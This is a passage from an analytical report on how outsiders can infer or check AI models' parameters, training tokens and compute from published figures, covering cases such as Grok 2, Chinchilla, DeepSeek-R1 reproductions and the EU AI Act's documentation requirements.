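The file-size error probably came from reading gibibytes as gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, 269.5 billion parameters occupy 539 billion bytes, or 502 GiB, which the model page appears to list as "approximately 500 GB". The user divided 500 billion bytes by two, which gives 250 billion parameters.

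The guess based on Grok-1 rests on the assumption that xAI reused that model's design for Grok 2. xAI announced that Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters, of which 25% were active. Applying both numbers to Grok 2 would give 79 billion active parameters. The real count is higher because every token in Grok 2 passes through two of the eight experts and also a large shared block, which has 51.5 billion parameters across all layers.

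The detailed count on Hugging Face also contains an error. Its components add up to 268.6 billion parameters, about 0.9 billion less than its stated total. The attention row lists 8.8 billion, but multiplying its listed dimensions gives 9.7 billion, which accounts for the difference.

The active parameter count also helps check Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2. With 115 billion active parameters, that much compute would process 43 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B at about the same time. With Thompson's estimate of 15 trillion tokens, Grok 2 would have taken only 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Musk's claimed tenfold increase would put Grok 3 at 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁶. The weights show that Epoch AI's compute estimate, Thompson's token estimate, or both must be far off, but xAI has not published the token count needed to tell which.

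Thompson claims a success with Grok 3, which he put at about 3 trillion parameters in July 2025. He reports that he left the estimate unchanged and that xAI's later disclosures matched it. Leaving an estimate unchanged until it can be checked is the right procedure, but he chose this example himself, and his record also includes Grok 2. A company's statement is also weaker confirmation than a parameter count from the model's weight files. When xAI released Grok 2's weights, Musk said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months, and they would allow such a count.

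Direct measurement gives the most accurate results. OpenAI confirmed all five widths that Carlini and colleagues recovered through its API. The recall tests have no comparable confirmation, because they could be scored only on open models.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI grades the figures in its model database by how much its researchers had to assume. Each grade is meant to correspond to a 90% interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its interval.

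| Grade | Error allowed either way | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | The developer reported the figure, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | 10× | The number format or another important detail is also missing |
| Speculative | 31× | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses |

Each model has a single grade for its parameters, data and compute, based on the least certain of the three. A model with an exact parameter count can therefore still have a "speculative" grade.

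The Llama tests, where utilization was the only assumption, fit the "confident" grade. Their errors at 40% utilization were 1.2×, 1.6× and 2.9×, with the 2.9× error, for the 8B model, just inside the grade's limit of a factor of 3. Thompson's estimate for Grok 2 would also have been within that limit, although an estimate made without hardware or architecture details would normally get a lower grade.

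These results are too few to validate the grades. If the "confident" interval contained the truth only 70% of the time, three independent tests would still all pass about a third of the time. The Llama tests aren't independent, since one company trained all three models and counted their hours.

An estimate with Epoch AI's widest grade, "speculative", is almost impossible to refute because the grade allows for a factor of 31 either way. Epoch AI gives this grade to its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4. The resulting range runs from about a fifth of GPT-4's reported compute to nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI also gives a narrower probable range, 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. It reasons that Opus 4 was larger than Claude Sonnet 3.5, which probably used about as much compute as GPT-4, but GPT-4's own figure is speculative. If Anthropic published the compute, the narrower range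 would be the useful one to check against it.

### Recovering the Chinchilla data from a chart

Outsiders can also use reconstruction to find errors in published research. Hoffmann and colleagues did not release the results of their training runs for Chinchilla, but they published a chart with a point for each run. Each point's horizontal position showed compute, its vertical position showed model size, and its colour showed loss.

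Besiroglu and colleagues downloaded the paper and converted the chart to SVG, a format that stores each point's position and colour as numbers. They used the axis labels to convert positions into compute and parameters. The vertical axis had no tick marks, so they assumed the centre of each label marked its value. They then matched each point's colour to the chart's colour scale to get the loss. The scale had 256 colours, so they could recover the loss only to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs out of more than 400. They left out five with unusually high losses and very little data for their model size, and fitted the loss formula to the other 240.

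The implied ratio of 70 tokens per parameter was a sign that the original fit was wrong. The fit also predicted the recovered losses poorly, and its margins of error were far too small. The paper put the exponent relating optimal model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Part of the poor fit came from rounding. The paper printed the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a run on 100 billion tokens, using the rounded exponent makes the part of the predicted loss due to limited data 13% too high.

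Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the original paper's lead authors, explained on Twitter that the team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This gave a number so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants. The program also stopped early when the team repeated the fit to measure uncertainty, so the constants barely moved and the margins of error looked tiny.

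The refit also found that the best ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at budgets above 10²⁶ FLOP. Schaeffer and colleagues later found a likely reason why the paper's parameter counts didn't match the standard formula. Counting five blocks in each attention layer instead of four reproduced the listed count for 44 of the 50 models.

Meta's scaling law for Llama 3 has a similar rounding problem. Meta gives the best number of training tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is compute. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this formula gives 10.5 trillion tokens, which leaves enough compute for about 605 billion parameters. Meta's stated result is 16.55 trillion tokens and 402 billion parameters. Even the largest constants that would round to 0.29 and 0.53 give only 14.3 trillion tokens, so Meta may have truncated the constants instead of rounding them. For an outsider, the stated result is more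 reliable than extrapolating from the printed constants.

### Faults to look for

- Impossible utilization: A result above 100% means that an input is wrong, and one above about 80% on H100s is almost as suspect. A result above the developer's own range suggests missing chip-hours, as with the 54 days. The formula may also count different operations. One that Nvidia's Megatron team published for training time includes recomputation, so using it to calculate model FLOP utilization gives a result a third too high.

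- Circular use of benchmarks: If someone estimated a model's compute from its benchmark scores, that model will fit the curve relating scores to compute almost automatically. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study that relationship, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

- Shared sources: Two methods that agree closely may depend on the same input. Epoch AI calculated the cost of training Grok 4 from rental prices and again from hardware depreciation and electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both calculations depend on the estimated amount of chip time, so doubling it would roughly double both answers. Cottier and colleagues also compared rental prices with the cost of owning hardware, and the rental method gave costs about twice as high on average. That difference reveals something about prices, but neither comparison tests the chip-hours.

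- Mismatched stages: Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and energy cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, while Altman said that training had cost more than $100 million. The estimate looks at least 2.5 times too low, but Altman may have included experiments and salaries. Multiplying by the team's own allowance for experiments, 1.2 to 4, gives $48 million to $160 million before salaries.

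## Whether the reconstruction amounts to a recipe

A reconstruction with none of these faults may still not be enough for an outsider to rebuild the model. The published and derived figures amount to a recipe only if a competent team could use them, together with the public research literature, to train a model of the same quality at the same cost.

Microsoft AI uses a measure that can express how far such a team would fall short. It trains a series of models of one design and fits their losses on unseen text with

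L = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute and E, A and α are constants. If another design reaches a loss L′ with compute C′, Microsoft solves the formula for the compute that the first design would need to reach L′, and divides by C′. Microsoft calls the result the efficiency gain. Measured against the original model's design, a copy with a gain of 1 would be as good for the same compute, and a copy with a gain of 0.5 would need twice as much.

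"Cost" can mean the final run alone or the final run plus the experiments that led to it. The choice matters because final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget, by Denain and Wu's estimate.

### The case for yes

A developer settles on its totals after many experiments, so a rival who reads the totals learns some of the results without running the experiments. MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion, so a rival can see that such a sparse model works at full size and doesn't have to build denser ones to find out. The rival also knows that the whole approach worked, as the Nth Country physicists knew that a bomb was possible.

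If final runs make up 9.6% of a leader's research spending, a follower that could skip half of the rest would spend only about 55% as much as the leader.

There is some historical support for the view that published totals can help a follower. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Even so, growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did. A follower who starts 16 months after the leader, and knows all the methods discovered in between, would need about a quarter of the leader's compute to match its performance. Such a follower mainly needs to know how large a run to plan, which the totals show.

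The best example is the tokens-per-parameter ratio in 2022, which could be copied from two published totals, the number of training tokens and the number of parameters. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the ratio cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

But most of the follower's advantage in this argument comes from the literature, which a follower without the leader's totals would also have. The data also end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, and many developers have since become more secretive about their methods. The ratio was a special case because the public advice was wrong and one number could correct it.

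### Microsoft's models with the same totals

Microsoft developed MAI-Base-1 through several versions, and its measurements show how much a design can improve while the headline figures stay almost the same.

| Version | Active parameters | Total parameters | Layers | Experts used, of those available | Efficiency relative to version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 billion | 600 billion | 54 | 4 of 192 | 1.00 |
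| 3 | 23 billion | 600 billion | 54 | 4 of 192 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 23 billion | 611 billion | 66 | 8 of 512 | 1.69 |
| 5 (MAI-Base-1) | 35 billion | 1 trillion | 78 | 8 of 512 | 1.69 |

By the factor-of-six rule, training version 2, 3 or 4 on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an outsider would see three nearly identical models. But version 2 would need 69% more compute than version 4 to reach the same loss. Only the step from version 4 to version 5 changed the headline figures much, and it did not change the efficiency.

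Someone who had the parameter count and all the layer dimensions still could not detect the change from version 2 to version 3. In version 2, each expert accepted at most twice its average share of tokens and did not process any excess. Version 3 removed this limit, which also let Microsoft use a better method of distributing tokens among the experts.

Microsoft lists only the changes that affected its training systems and says that other changes also contributed to the gains, so the 1.40 does not measure the effect of removing the limit alone. Microsoft also made the measurements itself, on private tests in which coding counts for half of the score. Version 2 was an early design, and some of the later improvements came from published work, including Nvidia's method of compressing tokens. A follower who reads widely might therefore start well ahead of version 2. The 1.69 is better read as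 an example of how much the totals can leave out than as a penalty that every follower would face.

Microsoft AI also compared its models with open ones on four sets of text that it believes were not in any of the models' training data. One was the code of its own training software, and it commissioned the other three from outside vendors. Results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The table shows two of the four tests. Microsoft gives no token count for V3.2, so the table uses DeepSeek-V3's, and any later training would add to the compute in that row.

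| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Derived compute, in FLOP | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.2478 | 0.3853 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.2505 | 0.4075 |
| Microsoft's earlier 23B model | 23 billion | 30 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.2483 | 0.3937 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.2441 | 0.3844 |
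| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.2401 | 0.3788 |

Microsoft's model has 23 billion active parameters, 62% as many as DeepSeek-V3.2, and beat it on all four tests, by 3.4% in mathematics and by less than 1% on the others. Based on these token counts, however, Microsoft's model used about a quarter more compute, which weakens the evidence that its recipe was better.

Kimi K2's quality is harder to predict from totals. It beat Microsoft's 23-billion model on all four tests with about 28% less compute. Its larger total parameter count, a trillion against 612 billion, may explain part of that. Size can't explain why Kimi K2 almost matched MAI-Base-1 in mathematics, since the two models are nearly the same size and MAI-Base-1 used twice the compute. MAI-Base-1 was clearly ahead on code. Compute still mattered, since the two models with the most did best on every test,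 but it did not determine the order of the rest.

### Equal compute with different data

Comparisons between companies mix differences in data with differences in design. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by holding everything except the data constant. They collected 240 trillion tokens of web text and specified the architecture, training code and settings for five sizes of run. Each participant chooses the text, trains a model with the specified setup and scores it on a standard set of tests.

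The next table compares models with 7 billion parameters trained on two filtered web datasets, FineWeb-Edu and the team's own DCLM-Baseline. MMLU is the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, and guessing scores 25%. CORE combines 22 easier tests on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Dataset | Tokens | MMLU | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 26.3% | 38.7 |
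| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 37.3% | 41.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 38.3% | 44.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 50.8% | 48.9 |

With the same parameters, tokens and compute, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu got little more than a third of the exam questions right, while a model trained on the other dataset got half. Training on half as much of the better data also beat training on the full amount of FineWeb-Edu, so on these tests switching datasets helped more than doubling the compute. FineWeb-Edu was a strong baseline, since its makers had already filtered it for educational value. The better score does not seem to come from leaked exam questions, because it did not fall when the team removed text that overlapped with MMLU and trained again.

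Much of the improvement came from a choice that no published total reflects. The team trained a simple classifier to recognise good documents and kept the 10% of web pages it scored highest. The classifier learned from about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random web pages. The table shows how changing only the good examples affected models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens.

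| Examples of good text | CORE |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | 41.0 |
| An approximation of the sources OpenAI used for GPT-3's filter | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Web pages that Reddit users had linked to | 34.7 |

A rival who knew the parameters, the tokens, the raw source and the type of filter would still have had to find the setup in the top row. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing documents, so an experienced editor could not have picked that setup by eye. They caution that they could not do enough repeat runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. A six-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but some of the smaller gaps may not be.

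However, a rival could search for a good dataset with little compute. The ranking of ten datasets at the smallest size, which takes 26 chip-hours per run, correlated at 0.84 with the ranking at a size that takes 3,700 chip-hours. The ranking at the third size, which takes 740 chip-hours, correlated with it at 0.98. The team also released its dataset, DCLM-Baseline, so a rival doesn't need to repeat the search.

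Microsoft's experience at a much larger scale suggests that tests on small models can mislead. Its engineers made two data mixtures, one that was about half code and one with much more science. In small models, the science-heavy mixture did better on scientific text, as expected. They then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing nothing else. The science-heavy model led at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through and finished ahead on scientific text too.

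The engineers suspected two science sources with many near-duplicates. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Small models apparently learned a lot from them, while the large model ran out of new material. Each run took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so together the two used almost as much compute as pre-training MAI-Base-1. The totals for the two runs would be identical, so a rival could not use them to discover the problem with near-duplicates, but could learn about it from Microsoft's explanation without repeating the runs.

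### OPT-175B and BLOOM

The first serious attempts to match a closed language model had much more than totals to work from. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the layer dimensions, batch size, learning rate and share of training text from each source, as well as the totals of 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. OpenAI did not release the text or the weights.

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 and said it aimed to roughly match GPT-3. Two months later BigScience, a large research collaboration, released the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. OPT-175B was close to GPT-3 on average on the tests in Meta's paper, but the gap was larger in HELM, an independent comparison that Stanford researchers published later that year. In HELM, GPT-3 answered about 42% of a selection of MMLU questions correctly, while OPT-175B and BLOOM each got about 30%.

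BigScience trained BLOOM on 366 billion tokens, which works out to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a fifth more than GPT-3, so a lack of compute does not explain BLOOM's shortfall. The usual explanation is that BigScience wanted a multilingual model. The text covered 46 human languages and only about 30% of it was in English, so BLOOM trained on roughly 110 billion English tokens. Because BigScience had a different goal, BLOOM is a poor test of whether outsiders could copy GPT-3.

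OPT-175B is the fairer test. Commentators pointed to its data and its training run. Meta assembled the data largely from existing public collections, and it may have been less clean or varied than OpenAI's. Meta's published logbook records repeated hardware failures, at least 35 manual restarts, and several occasions when the loss spiked and engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint at a lower learning rate. Nobody has separated the effects of the data from those of the interruptions, since that would take another run of the same size. Both explanations concern things that GPT-3's published figures did not supply.

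### Reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a description of the method. It named its reinforcement-learning algorithm and said that it rewarded correct answers in the right format, but it withheld the training data and most of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce the model over the following months.

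DeepSeek did publish some totals, including the 800,000 worked examples it used to teach R1's style of reasoning to smaller models. Other teams built their own sets, usually by having R1 solve public problems and keeping the answers that passed a check. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for two sizes of student model.

| Project | Examples | Score, 32 billion parameters | Score, 7 billion parameters |
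|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6 | 55.5 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | – |
| Synthetic-1 | 894,000 | – | 30.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 | 31.3 |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | 73.0 | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3 | 20.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | – |

The number of training examples was a poor guide to performance. Light-R1 matched DeepSeek with a tenth as many examples, selected from problems that weaker models usually failed. Synthetic-1 used slightly more examples than DeepSeek but scored little more than half as well. Part of that gap may come from the starting model, because DeepSeek began with a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that the model's makers had specialised for mathematics.

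These projects also had R1 itself, which neither totals nor a written method could have given them. Training a model on R1's answers passes on much of what DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had achieved. The projects show that outsiders can copy a model whose outputs they can collect, which is different from reconstructing how its developer made it.

In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested the published method more directly by applying DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, to the same 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. DeepSeek had scored 47 on AIME 2024, but the team's first run scored 30. They suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper, and then worked out improvements of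 their own.

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight every token equally, so that long answers count for more | 42 |
| Skip problems that the model always or never solves | 50 |

The last change helps because when every attempt in a group gets the same score, none beats the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that group. The gain from each change depends partly on the order in which the team added them, but together the changes raised the score by 20 points, and the run took half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

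This team scored 30 points with DeepSeek's written method and gained the other 20 through its own engineering. It could also tell from DeepSeek's score of 47 that its first result was far below what the base model could do. Parameter counts, token counts and chip-hour totals would not have helped it identify any of the five changes. The team finished less than two months after R1's release, so withholding details that can't be recovered from published figures may still not protect a developer for long.

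The team published its code and data, and others used its findings. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI adopted the equal weighting of tokens and a separate limit on how fast unlikely tokens can gain probability. Microsoft then had to solve new problems because it chose not to train on any other company's model outputs. For example, the software excludes the least likely tokens when the model generates an answer. Microsoft found that including those tokens again in the training calculation could ruin a run within a few steps, a mistake that rivals who have read this can avoid.

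R1 started from DeepSeek-V3's base model, but none of the reinforcement-learning reproductions that Zhang and colleagues list did. Nearly all of them used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. They are good evidence about the method but provide little evidence about whether an outside team could have produced R1 itself at DeepSeek's cost.

More recently, *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether four AI agents, rather than human teams, could reproduce the claims of 100 machine-learning papers, which it divided into tiers called run, retrain and reimplement. Across the four agents, 23% of attempts succeeded in the run tier, 22% in the retrain tier and 10% in the reimplement tier, where, judging by the names, agents had the least to work with. Lack of computing power was apparently not the main obstacle, because the three agents with reported figures used only 10 to 26% of the chip-hours they were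 allowed. These were not the strongest models of 2026, and expert engineers might do much better. But the agents had whole papers to work from, which contain far more than a few totals.

### Which figures save a rival the most work

A competent team with only the totals would probably fail the test if cost means the cost of the final run. Microsoft's hidden design changes were worth a factor of up to 1.69 in compute, and the choice between two respectable datasets was worth a factor of more than 2. These factors come from different experiments and may overlap, so multiplying them could overstate the gap. A team could close much of the gap by running its own experiments, but it would then be doing the search that the totals were supposed to make unnecessary.

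The figures still differ in how much of that search they save. For a rival who knows the 2026 literature and already trains large models, a reasonable order is this:

| Rank | Figure | What the rival no longer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training compute, alongside the model's test results | How large a run it takes to reach that quality |
| 2 | Total parameters alongside active ones | How sparse a model can be and still work at full size |
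| 3 | Tokens or chip-hours for each training stage | How to divide the budget between stages |
| 4 | Tokens-per-parameter ratio | Little, since a twofold error costs about 4% more compute |
| 5 | Utilization | Whether its own systems are unusually slow, but not how to fix them |
| 6 | Run length, energy and cost | Almost nothing beyond what they reveal about compute |

Compute comes first because a run that is far too small wastes everything spent on it, and small experiments can't fully show what a large run will achieve. Sparsity comes second because it affects quality and studies still differ on the best share of active parameters. From a total parameter count, a rival could infer roughly what share a leader had chosen, but not whether the leader chose it for quality or to fit its hardware.

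The third row moves to the top of this order when a leader adds a training stage whose scale is still private. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, outsiders knew that reinforcement learning had worked but not how much of it OpenAI had done. The chip-hours for that stage would then have been the most useful figure OpenAI could release. DeepSeek later reported a figure for R1 that was only about 5% of the chip-hours it had used to train V3. If DeepSeek had published that figure with the model, rivals would have known at once that they had enough compute to try. By the time it did so, in September 2025, many of them had already tried.

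The tokens-per-parameter ratio would also rank higher if the public advice about it turned out to be wrong again. In 2022, knowing the right ratio was worth a factor of 2 to 4, far more than now. The best ratio is less settled for the many recent models with hundreds of experts than for dense models, so a well-tested figure from a leading developer could still be worth more than the fourth row suggests.

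If developers published the shares of code, science and other text in their training data, those shares would be among the most useful figures for a rival, especially where small experiments give the wrong answer. A rival can infer the outcome of Microsoft's two expensive runs from the company's final figure of 55% code. But the shares can't be calculated from the totals, and the tokenizer method that estimates them can be badly wrong. The shares also don't show which documents to use, a choice that made a large difference in DataComp-LM.

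How useful the figures are also depends on the rival's position. A company that can't afford the leader's compute gains little from knowing the amount, but a newcomer whose systems run slowly may learn more from the leader's utilization on the same hardware than from anything else in the table.

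## Choosing what to publish and in what form

Before releasing anything, a developer can run the calculations a rival would use, to learn which private figures the release would reveal. A regulator can do the same before deciding what developers must disclose.

### Reviewing a planned disclosure

Take an invented model called Heron. Its developer has announced that Heron uses 40 billion of its 800 billion parameters for each token, and wants to keep the number of training tokens private. Internally, it knows that training used 20 trillion tokens, 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 4.2 million H100-hours, which works out to 32% utilization in 16-bit format. A review of any new disclosure about Heron has five steps:

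1. List every figure already public, and note which training stages each one covers. Suppliers' announcements, stock-market filings, employees' talks and reports on the developer's other models all belong on the list.
2. Choose the figures to protect, and calculate the range an outsider could already give for each.
3. Add the planned figure and calculate the ranges again.
4. Compare the ranges before and after.
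5. Repeat the calculation with figures that may come out later, such as a utilization mentioned at a conference.

Quist's standard for classifiers applies here too. The reviewer should assume an expert reader who knows all the related public information. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know the private figures, because someone who knows them may choose assumptions that lead to them.

Suppose Heron's developer plans to publish the chip-hours. Without that figure, outsiders can only guess the number of training tokens from comparable mixture-of-experts models, which used roughly 15 to 40 trillion. With 4.2 million chip-hours and an assumed utilization of 20 to 40%, they would calculate 12 to 25 trillion. The two ranges overlap at 15 to 25 trillion, so publishing the chip-hours would rule out the upper part of the original range but would not reveal the exact token count.

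An older document could change that result. If the developer had reported 35% utilization for a similar model on the same chips, outsiders might allow for an error of a tenth either way and estimate 20 to 24 trillion tokens. The old figure would have been harmless until the new one appeared, so a reviewer who checked only the new one would miss the problem.

The first step can also show that outsiders can already work out the figure. If a supplier has announced that the developer's cluster has 8,192 H100s, and an executive has said that Heron took three weeks to train on all of them, anyone can calculate that training took about 4.1 million chip-hours, so withholding the official figure would annoy people without protecting anything.

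### Why checks and leaks come together

Outsiders can check a figure that a developer reports only if they can calculate it another way. They can use the same calculation to find the figure when the developer withholds it.

If Heron's developer publishes 4.2 million chip-hours without the token count, outsiders can only check whether the figure is plausible. Assuming 15 to 40 trillion tokens and 20 to 40% utilization, anything from 2.5 to 13.5 million hours would be plausible. Publishing the token count narrows the range to between 3.4 and 6.7 million. Publishing the utilization as well would let outsiders check the hours to within rounding. Analysts could defend DeepSeek's reported hours because the company had also published V3's parameter and token counts.

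The two accounting identities link seven quantities. If a developer publishes all seven, outsiders can check both identities. To hide the token count when the active parameter count is public, the developer must withhold compute and at least one factor in the machine equation, such as utilization, and outsiders can then no longer check either identity exactly.

A developer that keeps active parameters private can instead publish compute, chips, time, peak speed and utilization. Outsiders can check these figures against each other, but can work out only the product of parameters and tokens from them. The check is weak if the developer calculated the compute from the hardware figures. Heron's developer can't use this option because it has already announced the active parameters.

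An auditor or regulator can also receive all the figures privately and report whether they are consistent with each other. The public then relies on the reviewer's competence and independence instead of checking the figures itself.

### Exact values, rounding, bands and delay

The next table shows what outsiders could infer about Heron's tokens from each form of disclosure. The middle column assumes the developer discloses training compute, and the last column assumes it discloses chip-hours. The chip-hour calculations use 20 to 40% utilization.

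| What the developer does | Token range from compute | Token range from chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes neither figure | 15–40 trillion | 15–40 trillion |
| Publishes the exact value | 20 trillion | 12–25 trillion |
| Rounds to one significant figure | 19–23 trillion | 10–27 trillion |
| Gives a band from 1 to 10 (× 10²⁴ FLOP, or million hours) | 4–42 trillion | 3–59 trillion |
| Publishes the exact value after a year | 15–40 trillion until then | 15–40 trillion until then |
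| Tells only a regulator | 15–40 trillion | 15–40 trillion |
| Publishes everything, including tokens | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |

The exact, rounded and banded rows use the new figure alone. Outsiders can also use the starting range of 15 to 40 trillion, so they would learn nothing from the tenfold bands.

Rounding compute to one significant figure turns an exact token count into a range of about 10% either way. Rounding chip-hours makes little difference, as with gpt-oss-120b, because utilization is much less certain. How much rounding hides also depends on the first digit. A value rounded to 1 could be from 0.95 to 1.5, a range of 58%, while a value rounded to 9 could be from 8.5 to 9.5, a range of 12%. Bands whose edges increase by a constant ratio, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, avoid this.

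Readers can combine wide ranges to get narrower ones. If Heron's developer put compute between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and separately said that it used more than 10 trillion tokens, the token range would be 10 to 42 trillion. A single remark about a related model can narrow a range even further. If a developer reports 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens for one model and more than 10 trillion for its successor, then says that the successor used twice as much data, the first model must have used between 5 and 10 trillion tokens. The range has shrunk from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of two.

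Delaying publication keeps a figure secret while secrecy matters most, as with DeepSeek's late figure for R1's reinforcement learning. A developer that wants a delayed figure to be believed can publish, at the time of release, a cryptographic fingerprint of the figure combined with a long random number. When it later publishes the figure and the number, anyone can confirm that it didn't change the figure in between, though not that the figure was true to begin with.

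If a developer discloses a figure only to a regulator, rivals won't see it as long as the regulator keeps it confidential, but customers and researchers can't check it either. Full publication lets them check the most. It hurts the developer mainly by revealing details beyond the totals, because data mixtures and engineering explanations save a rival more work than a token count does.

### The EU documentation form

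The European Union's AI Act combines several of these options. Under its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers complete the *Model Documentation Form*, which assigns each item to one or more of three recipients: the AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models; national authorities; and downstream providers, who build products on the model. The table gives the minimum precision for the main aggregate figures.

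| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not included |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, each to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Not included |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
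| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |

Providers send the information meant for downstream companies without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request the information meant for itself and for national authorities, state a legal basis, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what the authorities receive.

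The energy row weakens the protection in the compute row. Heron's 4.2 million chip-hours would use about 5,400 megawatt-hours, assuming Epoch AI's overheads for Grok 4. A national authority that received this total and knew the chip type could estimate compute from energy instead of chip-hours. Allowing for the different overheads and 20 to 40% utilization, it would get 2.3 to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range of a factor of 3.3, compared with a factor of 10 from the order of magnitude alone.

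The authority could then estimate the number of active parameters, which has no numerical entry in the form. It would know the training data as 2 × 10¹³ tokens, meaning 15 to 25 trillion. It would get 7 to 111 billion active parameters from the order of magnitude of the compute, and 15 to 83 billion from the energy. Rounding the energy to one significant figure would barely change the second range, because most of the error comes from utilization. Reporting the energy as a tenfold band would remove its advantage over compute. If the EU wants national authorities to have less precise compute figures than the AI Office, it should give them less precise energy figures too.

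The AI Office can make a better check. Heron's run took 175,000 chip-days, which rounds to 2 × 10⁵. The rounded figure and the 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP together imply 22 to 37% utilization, so the Office would notice a badly wrong compute or hardware figure.

### How the Commission defines training compute

Two officials could still get different totals for the same run if they counted different things. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give providers two methods, which match the two accounting identities. For large dense models, the method that counts operations uses the factor-of-six rule with total parameters. That shortcut does not suit a mixture of experts such as Heron, for which it would give 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the correct total.

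The mistake would matter legally, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. This status also gives a range for the model's training compute. Someone who learned that Heron was below the threshold could conclude that it was trained on at most 42 trillion tokens.

Providers count a model's cumulative compute to assess whether it poses systemic risk. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples they later discard. They don't have to count compute used for failed experiments, safety tests, recomputation to save memory, or training a teacher model for distillation. An official who divided the cumulative total by six times the number of active parameters would overestimate the pre-training tokens of a model that used a lot of synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

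Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A report of 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore mean that the provider used anywhere from 3.4 to 6.2 × 10²⁴, or 14 to 26 trillion tokens for Heron. The second significant figure in the documentation form adds little if the provider uses the whole margin. The margin also blurs the legal threshold, since a provider that reported 8 × 10²⁴ could have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

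The error in an assumed utilization rate can easily exceed the margin. To justify a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, the Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models. For one with a billion parameters, it assumed 50% utilization of the H100s and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The chip-hours for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model implied utilization of only 14%. At that rate, the H100s would have performed 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in the same number of hours, less than a third of the Commission's estimate.

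The list of unnamed models is an example of the mosaic effect. The Commission describes "Model C" as a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba published both figures for the smallest Qwen 3 model, so anyone who knows that family can identify Model C.

### The public summary of training data

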